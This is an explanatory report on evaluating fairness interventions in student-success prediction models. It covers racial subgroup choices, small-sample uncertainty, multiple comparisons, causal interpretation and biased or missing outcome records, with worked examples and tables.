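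Without the intervention, the programmes would have reached a much larger share of people in need in some groups than in others. In Johnson County, that share was 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people. Separate cutoffs for each group made the two shares nearly equal. In all four programmes, the share of correct selections changed by less than a percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that improving fairness barely reduced overall accuracy. But some people still lost out. If the number of correct selections stays the same, the programme reaches one fewer White person in need for each additional Black or Hispanic person in need it reaches. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off.

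The loss of accuracy may be small because the lists were short. People just above and just below a strict cutoff are all likely to need help, so swapping some of them makes little difference. The researchers expect larger losses in programmes that can help more people, or where a model predicts much less well for one group.

Of the four programmes, only the jail programme had separate results for groups within a pooled racial category. Results for Hispanic people were broadly similar to those for Black people but varied more over time, partly because Hispanic people made up only about 11% of the data. Choosing the best model for each group separately worked less well for Hispanic people than adjusting a single model. Neither of the two education programmes compared racial groups.

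All these fairness results come from historical data. San José confirmed its model's accuracy in a four-month field trial, but the trial did not test whether the separate cutoffs affected people's lives.

### What a live test would need

None of these studies followed a fairness intervention in a live education system and measured the outcomes for each racial group. No other study that did so has turned up, although one may exist. The New York experiment comes closest, but it replaced a test with a better prediction and did not use a method designed to reduce differences between groups.

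A college could adapt its design by running the original and adjusted models on every student and randomly choosing which prediction staff see. Most students would probably get the same prediction from both models, and their outcomes would not show the effect of the change, so the comparison should focus on students whose two predictions differ. In New York, the predictions differed for 2,913 students in mathematics and 6,829 in English.

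A study needs enough students in each racial group to measure the effect on that group separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75% in one group, it would need about 2,500 students whose predictions differ between the two models, half of them assigned to each model. If the intervention changed only one prediction in ten and the study included everyone in the group, the average effect would shrink to half a percentage point and the study would need roughly 100 times as many students.

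The college would also have to record who saw each prediction, what they offered the student, and whether the student accepted, none of which Wisconsin recorded. It should then report course results and graduation for each racial group under each model, along with any change in how students felt staff treated them. If advisers have limited time, helping one student may leave less time for another in the comparison group. Randomly assigning whole colleges to one model or the other would avoid most of this problem, but it would require many more students.

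## Choosing the groups and measuring small ones

A college has to decide which racial groups to count before it can measure an intervention's effect on each one, and no level of detail is obviously right. Narrower groups can reveal harm that broader ones hide, but they contain fewer people, so their measured rates are less reliable.

### How finely to divide "Asian"

Gándara and colleagues' data have a single category for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trace this category to the late 1960s, when it was part of an effort to unite disparate groups. A 1997 federal standard separated Asian people from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, but researchers often still combine them. Both groups can be divided further. Asian people, for example, include Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and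 Asian Indian people.

*Why Disaggregation Matters* (2026) followed Asian American students in a large urban school district in the US Southwest. East Asian students generally scored higher than Southeast Asian students. Achievement gaps among the Asian American students did not narrow as they moved through school, and widened for some groups. A model that treats "Asian" as a predictor of success could therefore overestimate how well Southeast Asian students will do, and they might then miss out on tutoring. "Southeast Asian" is also a broad category, so splitting "Asian" in two could still hide differences between smaller groups.

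It might seem best to give a fairness method the finest labels available. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky tested this with 2018 census survey data from California. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods to predict people's incomes and, separately, whether they travelled more than 20 minutes to work. Each method saw the same people with one of three sets of labels:

- one combined Asian and Pacific Islander group;
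- two groups, Asian and Pacific Islander;
- more than ten groups, such as Hmong and Cambodian.

The researchers measured the largest gap in true positive rates across the ten or more fine groups, whichever labels the method had used in training. Training with the finest labels gave the smallest gap for some combinations of method and dataset but not others. On travel time, Kearns and colleagues' game between a Learner and an Auditor gave the smallest gap, 3 points, when trained with two groups.

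The researchers suggest that models may overfit very small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being combined. They expect fine-grained group labels to be safer in post-processing, where a method usually learns only one or two numbers per group, such as a cutoff.

The 3-point result needs some caution because the researchers calculated true positive rates by averaging the model's estimated probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no predictions. A model that gives nearly everyone the same probability will have small gaps on this measure, and travel time was hard to predict in another of their tests. The study provides stronger evidence that the best training labels vary than that two groups are better than ten.

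The category "Other" raised the same difficulty. In the 2000 census, 97% of people who chose it as their race also identified as Hispanic, so the group was far from a random mixture. Treating "Other" as its own group often gave the most accurate predictions of employment for its members. For income, some methods did better when the researchers moved each person in "Other" into the racial group of the most similar person in the data.

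A developer can therefore choose the group labels for training by experiment, but the evaluation should not depend on that choice. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky recommend evaluating the most specific groups possible, with error bars for small groups and results for the larger group they belong to.

### Merged groups in US schools

US schools have tried replacing separate groups with a merged one. The No Child Left Behind Act required schools to meet targets for each racial group, as well as for groups such as English learners and students with disabilities. In 2012, the federal government began giving states waivers from parts of the law. Education Week (2012) reported that at least nine of the first ten states with waivers could combine several of these groups into "super-subgroups". *ESSA Means the End of How These States Use 'Super Subgroups'* (Ujifusa, 2016) surveyed states and found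 that 25 of the 43 that answered were using them by 2016.

Merging groups was a reasonable way to hold schools accountable for small ones. A school with eight English learners and nine students with disabilities might have too few of either to be held accountable for them, but enough when it counted them together. However, EdTrust (2013), an education advocacy group, warned that a school could then make the required progress by helping English learners while students with disabilities made none. An intervention that closes a pooled gap by helping only Hispanic students has the same problem.

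Broad averages could hide racial gaps too. Florida's waiver let the state focus on the lowest-scoring quarter of students. Rufina Hernandez, who led a campaign that analysed the waivers, told WGCU (2013) about a high school that performed very well overall but whose separate results showed Black students doing poorly.

These examples show what merging groups can hide, but they don't show how often that happened. A later study of Kentucky schools with low-scoring groups found gains and suggested that the state's merged group might have contributed to them. EdTrust welcomed the gains but disputed that explanation in *NBER Study Makes Assertions About Supergroups Without Proof*.

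Schools can also get larger samples by combining grades or years. Gordon (2017), in *How state ESSA accountability plans can shine a statistically sound light*, compared these options using enrolment at 26,710 elementary schools. The table shows the share of third graders whose racial group would be too small to count if a state required at least 30 students.

| | No combining | Grades 3 to 5 together | Two years together | Four racial groups merged |
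|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38.9% | 12.4% | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 26.5% | 8.6% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 76.1% | 55.5% | 60.8% | 37.0% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 76.8% | 51.7% | 58.9% | 15.2% |

For Black and Hispanic students, combining grades covers more students than merging racial groups and still gives a separate result for each group. For the two smallest groups, merging is the only method that covers most students, but the result doesn't show how those students in particular are doing.

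The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, stopped states from using merged groups in place of separate ones. Gordon found that federal guidance still seemed to allow a merged group where the separate groups were too small to report. Oregon planned to use one only in those cases. The federal government told Delaware to revise a plan that used a merged group without the separate ones. In June 2026, the federal government let Indiana depart from another core ESSA requirement, on how much weight academic measures receive. *What Indiana's Accountability Waiver Means for States Rethinking School Improvement* (Herz, 2026) describes no change to the rule on merged groups.

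Oregon's approach would also work for testing a fairness intervention. A college could report results separately for every group that is large enough and use a merged group only for students it would otherwise leave out.

### The federal categories

Many organisations follow the federal racial categories, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets and which are still changing. OMB (2024) combined the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one and added a Middle Eastern or North African category, distinct from White. It also told agencies to collect more detail than the minimum categories unless they obtained an exemption.

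The 2024 standard remains in effect, but agencies have been slow to adopt it. OMB (2025) moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the administration is reconsidering the changes and that the Census Bureau has dropped plans to revise the race question in its largest survey in 2027.

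The 2030 census may not ask about race. In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting such questions, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". The proposal drew nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), and was not final when the comment period closed in November.

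Colleges would still have their own records. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, notes that the Department of Education is requiring colleges to report the race of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students. But if a college adopts the 2024 categories, some students it used to count as White will move to the new category. The White group's rates could then change even if the model has not, so comparisons across years should use the same categories.

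### How uncertain a small group's rate is

Suppose a model's true positive rate for a group would be 80% if the college could test it on an unlimited number of similar students. In any actual sample, the measured rate will be somewhat higher or lower by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of students used to calculate it. For a true positive rate, n is the number of finishers, not the size of the whole group.

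| Finishers | 95% margin around a rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many students. At the attainment rate Gándara and colleagues report, a college would need about 90 Black students in its test data to have 50 finishers. If it keeps a fifth of its records for testing, it would need about 450 Black students in all.

A gap between two groups is even less certain, because both rates have sampling error. If two groups have 50 finishers each and rates of about 80%, the margin of error on the gap is about 16 points.

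The formula works badly for very small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model predicts success for 12 of 13 finishers, the formula gives an upper limit above 100% for the true positive rate. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 67% to 99%. If the same model predicts success for none of six non-finishers, the Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from 0% to 39%. These counts would produce the rates for Black students in one split of Gándara and colleagues' draft, so that split could provide very little evidence about how the model treated Black students.

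### Why the largest gap tends to be too large

The largest gap is especially sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's actual true positive rate is 80% for every group. The measured rates will still differ by chance, and the largest gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest. The table shows how large this gap would be on average, in percentage points.

| Number of groups | 50 finishers in each | 500 finishers in each |
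|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 6 |
| 20 | 21 | 7 |

An intervention that made five small groups perfectly equal would therefore still seem to leave a gap of about 13 points. Gándara and colleagues found a gap only slightly larger, 15 points, between the false negative rates of Asian and Hispanic students before any intervention.

The bias is smaller when the real gaps are large, because the same groups then come out highest and lowest nearly every time. It is worst when a model is close to fair, which is when a developer most needs to know whether the remaining gap is real. It also makes a model look less fair when a developer divides the same students into more groups, so the largest gap across ten groups is not comparable with the largest gap across five.

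To check how much of the gap might be due to chance, a developer can shuffle the group labels among the finishers, recalculate the largest gap, and repeat this thousands of times. If shuffled labels often produce a gap as large as the real one, there is little evidence that the model recognises finishers in some groups more often than in others. The shuffled groups must be the same sizes as the real ones because small groups produce the most extreme rates.

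### False alarms from repeated comparisons

Researchers who test four interventions on five groups with four fairness measures make 80 comparisons. If no intervention had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about four would still look statistically significant. A researcher could easily mistake these for real effects and conclude, for example, that a method hurts multiracial students on predictive equality.

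With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20. This works whether or not the comparisons are related, but it widens every margin of error by about half. For a rate of 80% among 50 finishers, the margin grows from 11 points to 17.

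Wider margins make real harm easier to miss, which may be worse than a false alarm when the purpose is to protect a small group. A better approach is to choose a few main comparisons in advance and correct only for those. Researchers can treat any other surprising result as a lead and check it on new students.

A similar problem arises when a developer tries 12 interventions and keeps the one with the smallest gap. That gap will probably be larger on new students, because it was small partly by chance.

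### Comparing predictions for the same students

Small groups are easier to study when a developer runs the original and adjusted models on the same test students. Most students will usually get the same prediction from both, so the comparison depends only on those whose predictions change. If n finishers include g who gain a correct prediction and l who lose one, then:

change in true positive rate = (g − l) / n

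95% margin = 1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

In the earlier example, the model correctly identified 200 of 250 Black finishers before the intervention and 190 afterwards, a loss of 4 percentage points. If a researcher treated these as two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the change would run from −11.3 to +3.3 points, so the loss could be due to chance. The next table shows the possible results of a paired comparison, depending on how many predictions changed.

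| | Lost a correct prediction | Gained one | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black students, if few predictions changed | 14 | 4 | −4 points | −7.3 to −0.7 |
| Black students, if many changed | 40 | 30 | −4 points | −10.5 to +2.5 |
| Hispanic students | 5 | 35 | +12 points | +7.3 to +16.7 |

If few predictions changed, the loss for Black students is fairly clear. By McNemar's test, if gains and losses were equally likely, 18 changes would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time. If many predictions changed, the same net loss could easily be due to chance, although 40 students would still have lost a correct prediction.

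To show that the intervention affected Black and Hispanic students differently, researchers should also compare the two groups' changes directly. One change can be statistically significant and the other not simply because the groups differ in size. Here the changes differ by 16 points. With few changes among Black students, the 95% interval for that difference is about 10 to 22 points, which is good evidence of unequal effects.

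A paired comparison assumes that neither model was trained on the test students and that those students resemble the ones the college will score in future. The result applies only to the two trained models compared, and retraining them on new data could change it. Exponentiated gradient reduction chooses randomly among a collection of models, so researchers should average each student's prediction over the whole collection to remove the resulting noise.

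Gándara and colleagues averaged their results over many random splits. Studies that do this can avoid intervals that are much too narrow by resampling students and keeping all of each student's predictions together.

### Borrowing from other groups and other data

When a group is small, researchers can improve its estimate by using other data. The simplest option is to add more members of the same group, for example by combining students from several entering classes. This assumes that neither the students nor the meaning of the outcome changed much between years.

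Partial pooling borrows from other groups instead. It moves each group's measured rate towards the overall rate, and moves small groups furthest:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the groups' real rates typically differ from the overall rate, and s is the sampling error of the group's own rate (its 95% margin divided by 1.96). Suppose the overall true positive rate is 80%, τ is 5 points, and a model correctly predicts 66% of one group's finishers. With 50 finishers, the group's own rate has a weight of 0.36, and the estimate is 75%. With 500 finishers, the weight is 0.85 and the estimate is 68%.

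These estimates are more accurate on average than the raw rates and exaggerate the largest gap less. But the method assumes no prior reason to expect any particular group to be unusual. It also needs an estimate of τ, which is very uncertain with only five groups. If the model really recognises only 66% of a small group's finishers, partial pooling hides more than half of that group's shortfall. This is a mild form of the problem that separate reporting is meant to solve, so a report should also show the raw counts.

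Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, measured fairness in small groups by also using data from other groups and outside sources. They studied a model that helped a Midwestern health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. Their earlier analysis had put everyone who was neither white nor Black into one group. They considered that group of little use because it combined, for example, Asian and American Indian patients.

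Their new method starts from an identity:

group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases)

A case is a patient who, without a transfer, would have died or returned to hospital within 30 days, and a missed case is one whom the model rated as low risk. If the model misses 20% of all cases, and a group accounts for 4% of all cases but 6% of missed cases, the model misses 30% of that group's cases. Wastvedt and colleagues estimated the two shares with models based on patients' health records, so the estimates also used data from patients outside the group.

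This assumes that patients with the same records have the same underlying risk, whatever their race. Violating the assumption did little harm in the researchers' simulations, but it may be a strong assumption to make about students. When Bird and colleagues added race to their course model in Virginia, the bias against Black students fell, which suggests that the other records had not captured every difference between the groups.

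The outside data came from 8,449 other patients in the same health system, who had no COVID-19 risk score. Wastvedt and colleagues used these data to learn how health records relate to race, and chose how much weight to give them based on the data. The weight was 0.004, so the outside data contributed almost nothing.

Borrowing information from other groups helped more. The interval for the false negative rate among Black patients became much narrower, although the model had missed only 11 cases among them. But for the roughly 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the interval ran from 0% to 100%.

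Whether a developer can use one group's data in place of another's also depends on what the model predicts. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky trained models on one group at a time and tested them all on Black women. For income, models trained on white men ranked Black women about as well as models trained on Black women did, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. For travel time, models trained on white men did worse, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.67. This check requires enough people from the small group to test on, so it is hardest to run when the group is very small, which is also when another group's data would help most.

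### A procedure for testing an intervention

A college could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, list the racial groups at the finest level in its records, and decide which groups it will merge if they turn out to be too small.
2. Name the harm that matters most for the intended use. In admissions, this might be a fall in a group's true positive rate. In advising, it might be a rise in the false positive rate.
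3. Decide how large a loss would count, such as 3 points, and explain why.
4. Run the original and adjusted models on the same students, none of whom were in the training data.
5. For each group, report the numbers of students, finishers and non-finishers, the selection rate and all the error rates before and after, and how many students gained or lost a correct prediction.
6. Give an interval for each change and for the differences between groups that others might pool. Correct the main comparisons for their number.
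7. Judge each group by its whole interval, not just by whether the result is statistically significant.

With a limit of 3 points, the last step might look like this:

| Interval for the change in true positive rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −9 to −4 points | The group suffered a loss large enough to count |
| −7 to −1 points | The group lost something, but perhaps less than 3 points |
| −2 to +3 points | Any loss was smaller than 3 points |
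| −12 to +8 points | Unknown |

Ruling out a loss can take many students. Suppose an intervention changes the predictions of 7% of a group's finishers, with equal gains and losses. The college would need about 600 finishers in that group for an 80% chance of showing that any loss was smaller than 3 points. If the intervention changed 28% of predictions, the college would need about 2,400.

Many groups at a single college will be smaller than that. The college may be unable to publish very small counts because of student privacy, but it should still list those groups and mark the effect on them as unknown. If it left them out or reported only a merged result, readers might assume the intervention was safe for those students.

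## When differences between subgroups mislead

A college could misread a table of results by subgroup even with thousands of students in every group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl (who also led the hospital study described earlier), Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities. They also argue that the comparison itself may be invalid when some people are missing from the data.

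### Accurate scores, unequal error rates

Suppose two groups have 200 students each. In group A, half the students have a 0.9 chance of finishing and half have a 0.6 chance. In group B, half have a 0.6 chance and half have a 0.3 chance. The model scores every student at their true chance of finishing, so it is perfectly calibrated. For example, 60% of the students with a score of 0.6 finish. The model predicts success for anyone with a score above 0.5.

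| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who finish | 150 | 90 |
| Predicted to succeed | 200 | 100 |
| True positive rate | 150 / 150 = 100% | 60 / 90 = 67% |
| False positive rate | 50 / 50 = 100% | 40 / 110 = 36% |

The model badly violates equalized odds, yet it treats students with the same chance alike. Those with a 0.6 chance get the same prediction in either group. The error rates differ because only group A has students with a 0.9 chance and only group B has students with a 0.3 chance.

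Now suppose the college tutors everyone the model predicts will fail, and that these chances describe what happens without tutoring. At first, the 100 students with a 0.3 chance get a tutor. To equalise the rates, the college could predict success for everyone in group B, as the model already does for group A, but then nobody would get a tutor. Or it could keep 100 tutoring places and divide them so that both groups have the same rates (82% and 65%). The last column shows the best way to do this.

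| Students tutored | One cutoff | Success predicted for all | Equal rates, 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 0.9 chance | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Group A, 0.6 chance | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Group B, 0.6 chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, 0.3 chance | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| Tutored students who would otherwise not finish | 70 | 0 | 56 |

In the last column, 45 students with a 0.3 chance of finishing lose their tutors, mostly to students who were twice as likely to finish without one. This is an overall loss only if tutoring helps the weakest students at least as much as the others. Pfohl and colleagues also limit their argument to cases where accurate prediction serves every group.

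In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that enforcing equal rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. One of their examples compares White and Asian people, whom education researchers often pool. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using data on about 15,000 US adults. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients at relatively high risk would then miss a test, while some low-risk White patients would have one they didn't need. Neither group would gain, because there is no shortage of tests.

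Making predictions worse can even equalize false positive rates. In an earlier, 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the COMPAS risk scores of Black defendants less informative by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the AUC of the scores for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than random.

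Opposite kinds of treatment can also produce the same group statistics. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes two invented cases in which police search "red" and "blue" drivers. Each group's search rate, and the share of its searches that find something, are the same in both cases, and these figures suggest discrimination against red drivers. But in the second case, police search blue drivers once suspicion reaches 25% and red drivers only once it reaches 30%, so they are harsher on blue drivers.

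### What the causal diagrams predict

Pfohl and colleagues use diagrams to work out which measures should be equal across groups. Each diagram links the predictors, the outcome and the group. An arrow from the predictors to the outcome means the predictors influence the outcome, as when better preparation helps a student finish. An arrow in the other direction means the outcome influences the predictors, as when a disease causes symptoms.

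In the diagrams, a two-headed arrow between the group and the predictors or outcome represents an unmeasured factor, perhaps family wealth, that differs between groups. The diagrams don't show race as a cause.

The next table covers the four simplest diagrams. The last column assumes that the model predicts as well as possible without using race.

| Diagram | What differs between groups | What is equal across groups |
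|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The predictors, but people with the same predictors have the same chance | Outcomes among people with the same predictors or score |
| Outcome shift | The chance among people with the same predictors | None of the measures considered |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but people with the same outcome have similar predictors | True and false positive rates |
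| Presentation shift | The predictors among people with the same outcome | None of the measures considered |

Two more diagrams combine the first pair and the second pair, and they also guarantee none of these equalities. If the model does use race and predicts as well as possible for each group, people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in all six diagrams. But none of the six guarantees equal overall performance across groups.

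Equalized odds follows only from label shift, and only if the model ignores race. A college that expects any good model to satisfy equalized odds therefore assumes that the outcome affects the predictors. This is plausible for a disease, which causes the symptoms used to predict it, but odd for a degree, which students earn years after the high school grades used to predict it.

The worked example is a case of covariate shift, where the best possible model predicts no better with a student's race as an input. Real student data may differ, since adding race reduced the bias in Bird and colleagues' course model.

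### Comparing similar students

If raw rates mislead, an evaluator can compare students who are alike in some respect. Pfohl and colleagues propose conditional independence tests, which check whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome once we know something else about a person. When that something is the model's score R, the condition is:

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r), for every score r and group a

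They carry out such tests by reweighting. The evaluator chooses a control variable V, such as the score or the predictors, and gives each person in the data a weight proportional to Pr(A = a | V), the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. The weighted population then has the same mix of V as group a. The test statistic is:

T = performance in group a − performance in the weighted population

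For group B in the example, with the score as V, the weights are 0 for students who score 0.9, 0.5 for those who score 0.6 and 1 for those who score 0.3. The weighted population has the same true positive rate as group B, 67%, so T is zero and the different mix of scores explains the whole gap.

Suppose instead that only 40% of the group B students with a score of 0.6 finished. Group B's true positive rate would be 57.1% and the weighted population's 62.5%, so T would be −5.4 points. This would show that students with a score of 0.6 finish at different rates in the two groups. Those rates would differ by 20 points, but T understates the gap because the weighted population includes group B itself.

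Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 70,000 people for each diagram, and the results generally matched what they expected. They then used census survey data from California to predict two outcomes for six racial groups. Race added little to predictions of whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other predictors explained more of the differences in performance. When the outcome was whether people with low incomes had public health insurance, race improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other predictors generally did not explain the differences.

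The size of a gap does not show where it came from. The simulations are a fair test of the mathematics because the researchers knew which diagram had produced the data. Nobody knows which diagram produced the census data, and the tests can only rule out some diagrams. The study also pooled American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people as "Other". The income scores from the model without race meant something different for this group than for others, but the results can't show which of its members were affected.

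These tests can also miss unfairness. If the college gave everyone in group A a score of 0.75 and everyone in group B a score of 0.45, the scores would still be calibrated, because those are the groups' average completion rates. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model would predict failure for all of group B, including the students who have the same chance of finishing as half the students in group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their own income and credit history.

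Using the predictors as the control variable has a different weakness. If the predictors almost reveal a student's race, perhaps because they identify segregated high schools, few students in other groups will be similar. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group itself, so T is close to zero however the model treats that group. A poorly fitted model can also pass this test, because the test does not separate errors that better modelling would fix from those that would remain.

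### When students are missing from the data

Missing records can distort either kind of comparison, depending on why they are missing. The next table uses the original scores from the worked example and changes only which group B students are in the test data.

| Group B test data | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share with a score of 0.6 who finish | Share with a score of 0.3 who finish |
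|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67% | 36% | 60% | 30% |
| Half the students with a score of 0.3 are missing | 80% | 53% | 60% | 30% |
| Half the non-finishers are missing | 67% | 36% | 75% | 46% |

When low-scoring students are missing, the error rates change but the scores still match the outcomes. Missing non-finishers don't affect the error rates, but they make the scores look too low. If both scores and outcomes affect who is missing, the error rates and the match between scores and outcomes can both be misleading.

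The problem is harder to notice if the college also trains its model on incomplete data. A model trained without half of group B's non-finishers would learn scores of 0.75 and 0.46. It would look perfectly calibrated on the remaining records but would overestimate group B students' chances of finishing by about 15 percentage points, so some of them could miss out on tutoring. Pfohl and colleagues' proposed tests would not detect this either, because they would use the same incomplete records. The college would need to know why the records were missing.

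This affects Anahideh and colleagues' student data, discussed earlier, because the Black students with incomplete records had been less successful than the others.

A college sees how well students do there only if it admits them, so the admissions decision itself causes the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a policy can accept equally qualified people from each group without making the groups equally qualified overall. The paper fills in the unknown outcomes with predictions, but errors in those predictions can distort the fairness measure. Gándara and colleagues' sample also included only students who had attended a four-year institution, so it provides little evidence about how an admissions model would treat people who never got into one.

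### When the recorded outcome is wrong or unfair

A true positive rate depends on records of who succeeded. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness often acknowledge that such records may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

Some records are wrong, as when a college counts a student who transferred and graduated elsewhere as a dropout. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) found that label noise of just 3% to 4% or so could be enough to reverse a conclusion about whether COMPAS scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), researchers deliberately changed some labels and found that calibration error shifted 1.5 times as much, on average, for the minority group as for the majority. The paper notes that real errors may do less damage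 than these artificial ones.

A record can also be accurate and still reflect unequal treatment. Suppose that 20 of the 100 group B students with a 0.3 chance of finishing dropped out only because the college gave them less financial aid than similar students in group A. The score is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 did finish, and the degree records would not show which 20 students dropped out for this reason. For tutoring, 0.3 may still be a useful estimate of who is unlikely to finish under current conditions. But if the college used the same score in admissions, it would penalize future applicants for its own unequal treatment.

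Giving a model more information about each person does not necessarily improve it. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) give the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences and may be less likely to offend again, but heavy policing makes another arrest more likely. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but may worsen its predictions of crime.

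Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Leaving out a predictor improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same values of the other predictors, it is positively associated with the recorded outcome and negatively associated with the true one, or the reverse. Researchers can check the first association in their data, but they rarely observe the true outcome, so the decision whether to include the predictor often depends on an assumption about the second.

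Adding more people from a disadvantaged group to the training data can also hurt that group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that even with fairly weak bias in its labels, a group could be better off if developers left it out of the training data completely. Jeong and colleagues' similar result does not require biased labels, since differences in base rates could explain it.

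Researchers who study educational tests face a similar problem. According to *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), differences between groups are usually a mix of real differences and bias, and separating the two takes causal reasoning and knowledge of the subject.

### How much of the criticism survives a before-and-after comparison

The criticism is strongest for comparisons between two groups under one model. To evaluate an intervention, a college can instead compare predictions for the same students before and after it. Their base rate is the same both times, so it cannot explain a change in their true positive rate. If the true positive rate falls, some students who finished were predicted correctly before the intervention but incorrectly after it.

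Even so, a better model can have a lower true positive rate. Suppose the original model predicted success for everyone in group B and the new one uses the accurate scores. The true positive rate falls from 100% to 67%, but 100 students now qualify for tutoring, 70 of whom would not have finished without it. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, giving a model access to group membership often raised either the true positive rate or the true negative rate and lowered the other, even when predictions improved overall.

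Comparing results before and after an intervention does not correct for biased records. In the earlier example, the intervention cut the number of correctly identified Black finishers from 200 to 190 out of 250. Suppose the college had overlooked another 30 Black students who transferred and finished elsewhere, and the model predicted success for 5 of them before the intervention and 20 after it. The actual true positive rate would have risen from 73% to 75%, although the college's records showed a fall from 80% to 76%.

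The college can work out how large such an error must be to change its conclusion. The recorded loss would disappear if the overlooked finishers had a net gain of 10 correct predictions. This is more informative than a general warning that the data may be biased. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this approach, called sensitivity analysis, for biased labels and for selection.

A comparison that drops students with incomplete records could also show no harm when an intervention mainly hurts those students.

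Despite this criticism, comparing groups shows who bears a model's mistakes, even when a gap does not prove that the model is faulty. In the worked example, the model wrongly predicts failure for one in three group B students who finish, and for no group A students. If a college rejects a student because of such a prediction, the mistake is no less of a burden for that student when the model is accurate.

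The gap may not be inevitable either, because the scores are only as accurate as the college's current predictors allow. Suppose better information showed that, of the 100 students with a score of 0.3, 20 had a 0.9 chance and 80 had a 0.15 chance. With the same cutoff, group B's true positive rate would rise from 67% to 87%, and its false positive rate would rise only from 36% to 38%. The college would still tutor 68 of the 70 of these students who would otherwise have dropped out.

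### What a subgroup table can support

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that evaluators should document the choices behind an evaluation, because those choices affect what anyone can conclude from it. Different claims about a fairness intervention need quite different amounts of support.

| Claim | What it needs besides the table |
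|---|---|
| Among tested students whom the college recorded as finishing, more Black students lost a correct prediction than gained one | Nothing |
| The intervention would affect future Black students in the same way | A small enough margin of error, and test students who resemble future ones |
| The model now overlooks more Black students who could succeed | Outcome records that reflect what students could achieve |
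| The gap between Black and White students comes from a fault in the model | A causal diagram, comparable students in both groups, and accurate records |
| The intervention made Black students better off | Evidence of how staff used the predictions and what happened to the students |

The first claim is modest, but it refutes any statement that no tested Black student lost a correct prediction through the intervention. It requires no causal assumptions, and a pooled table could not have supported it.
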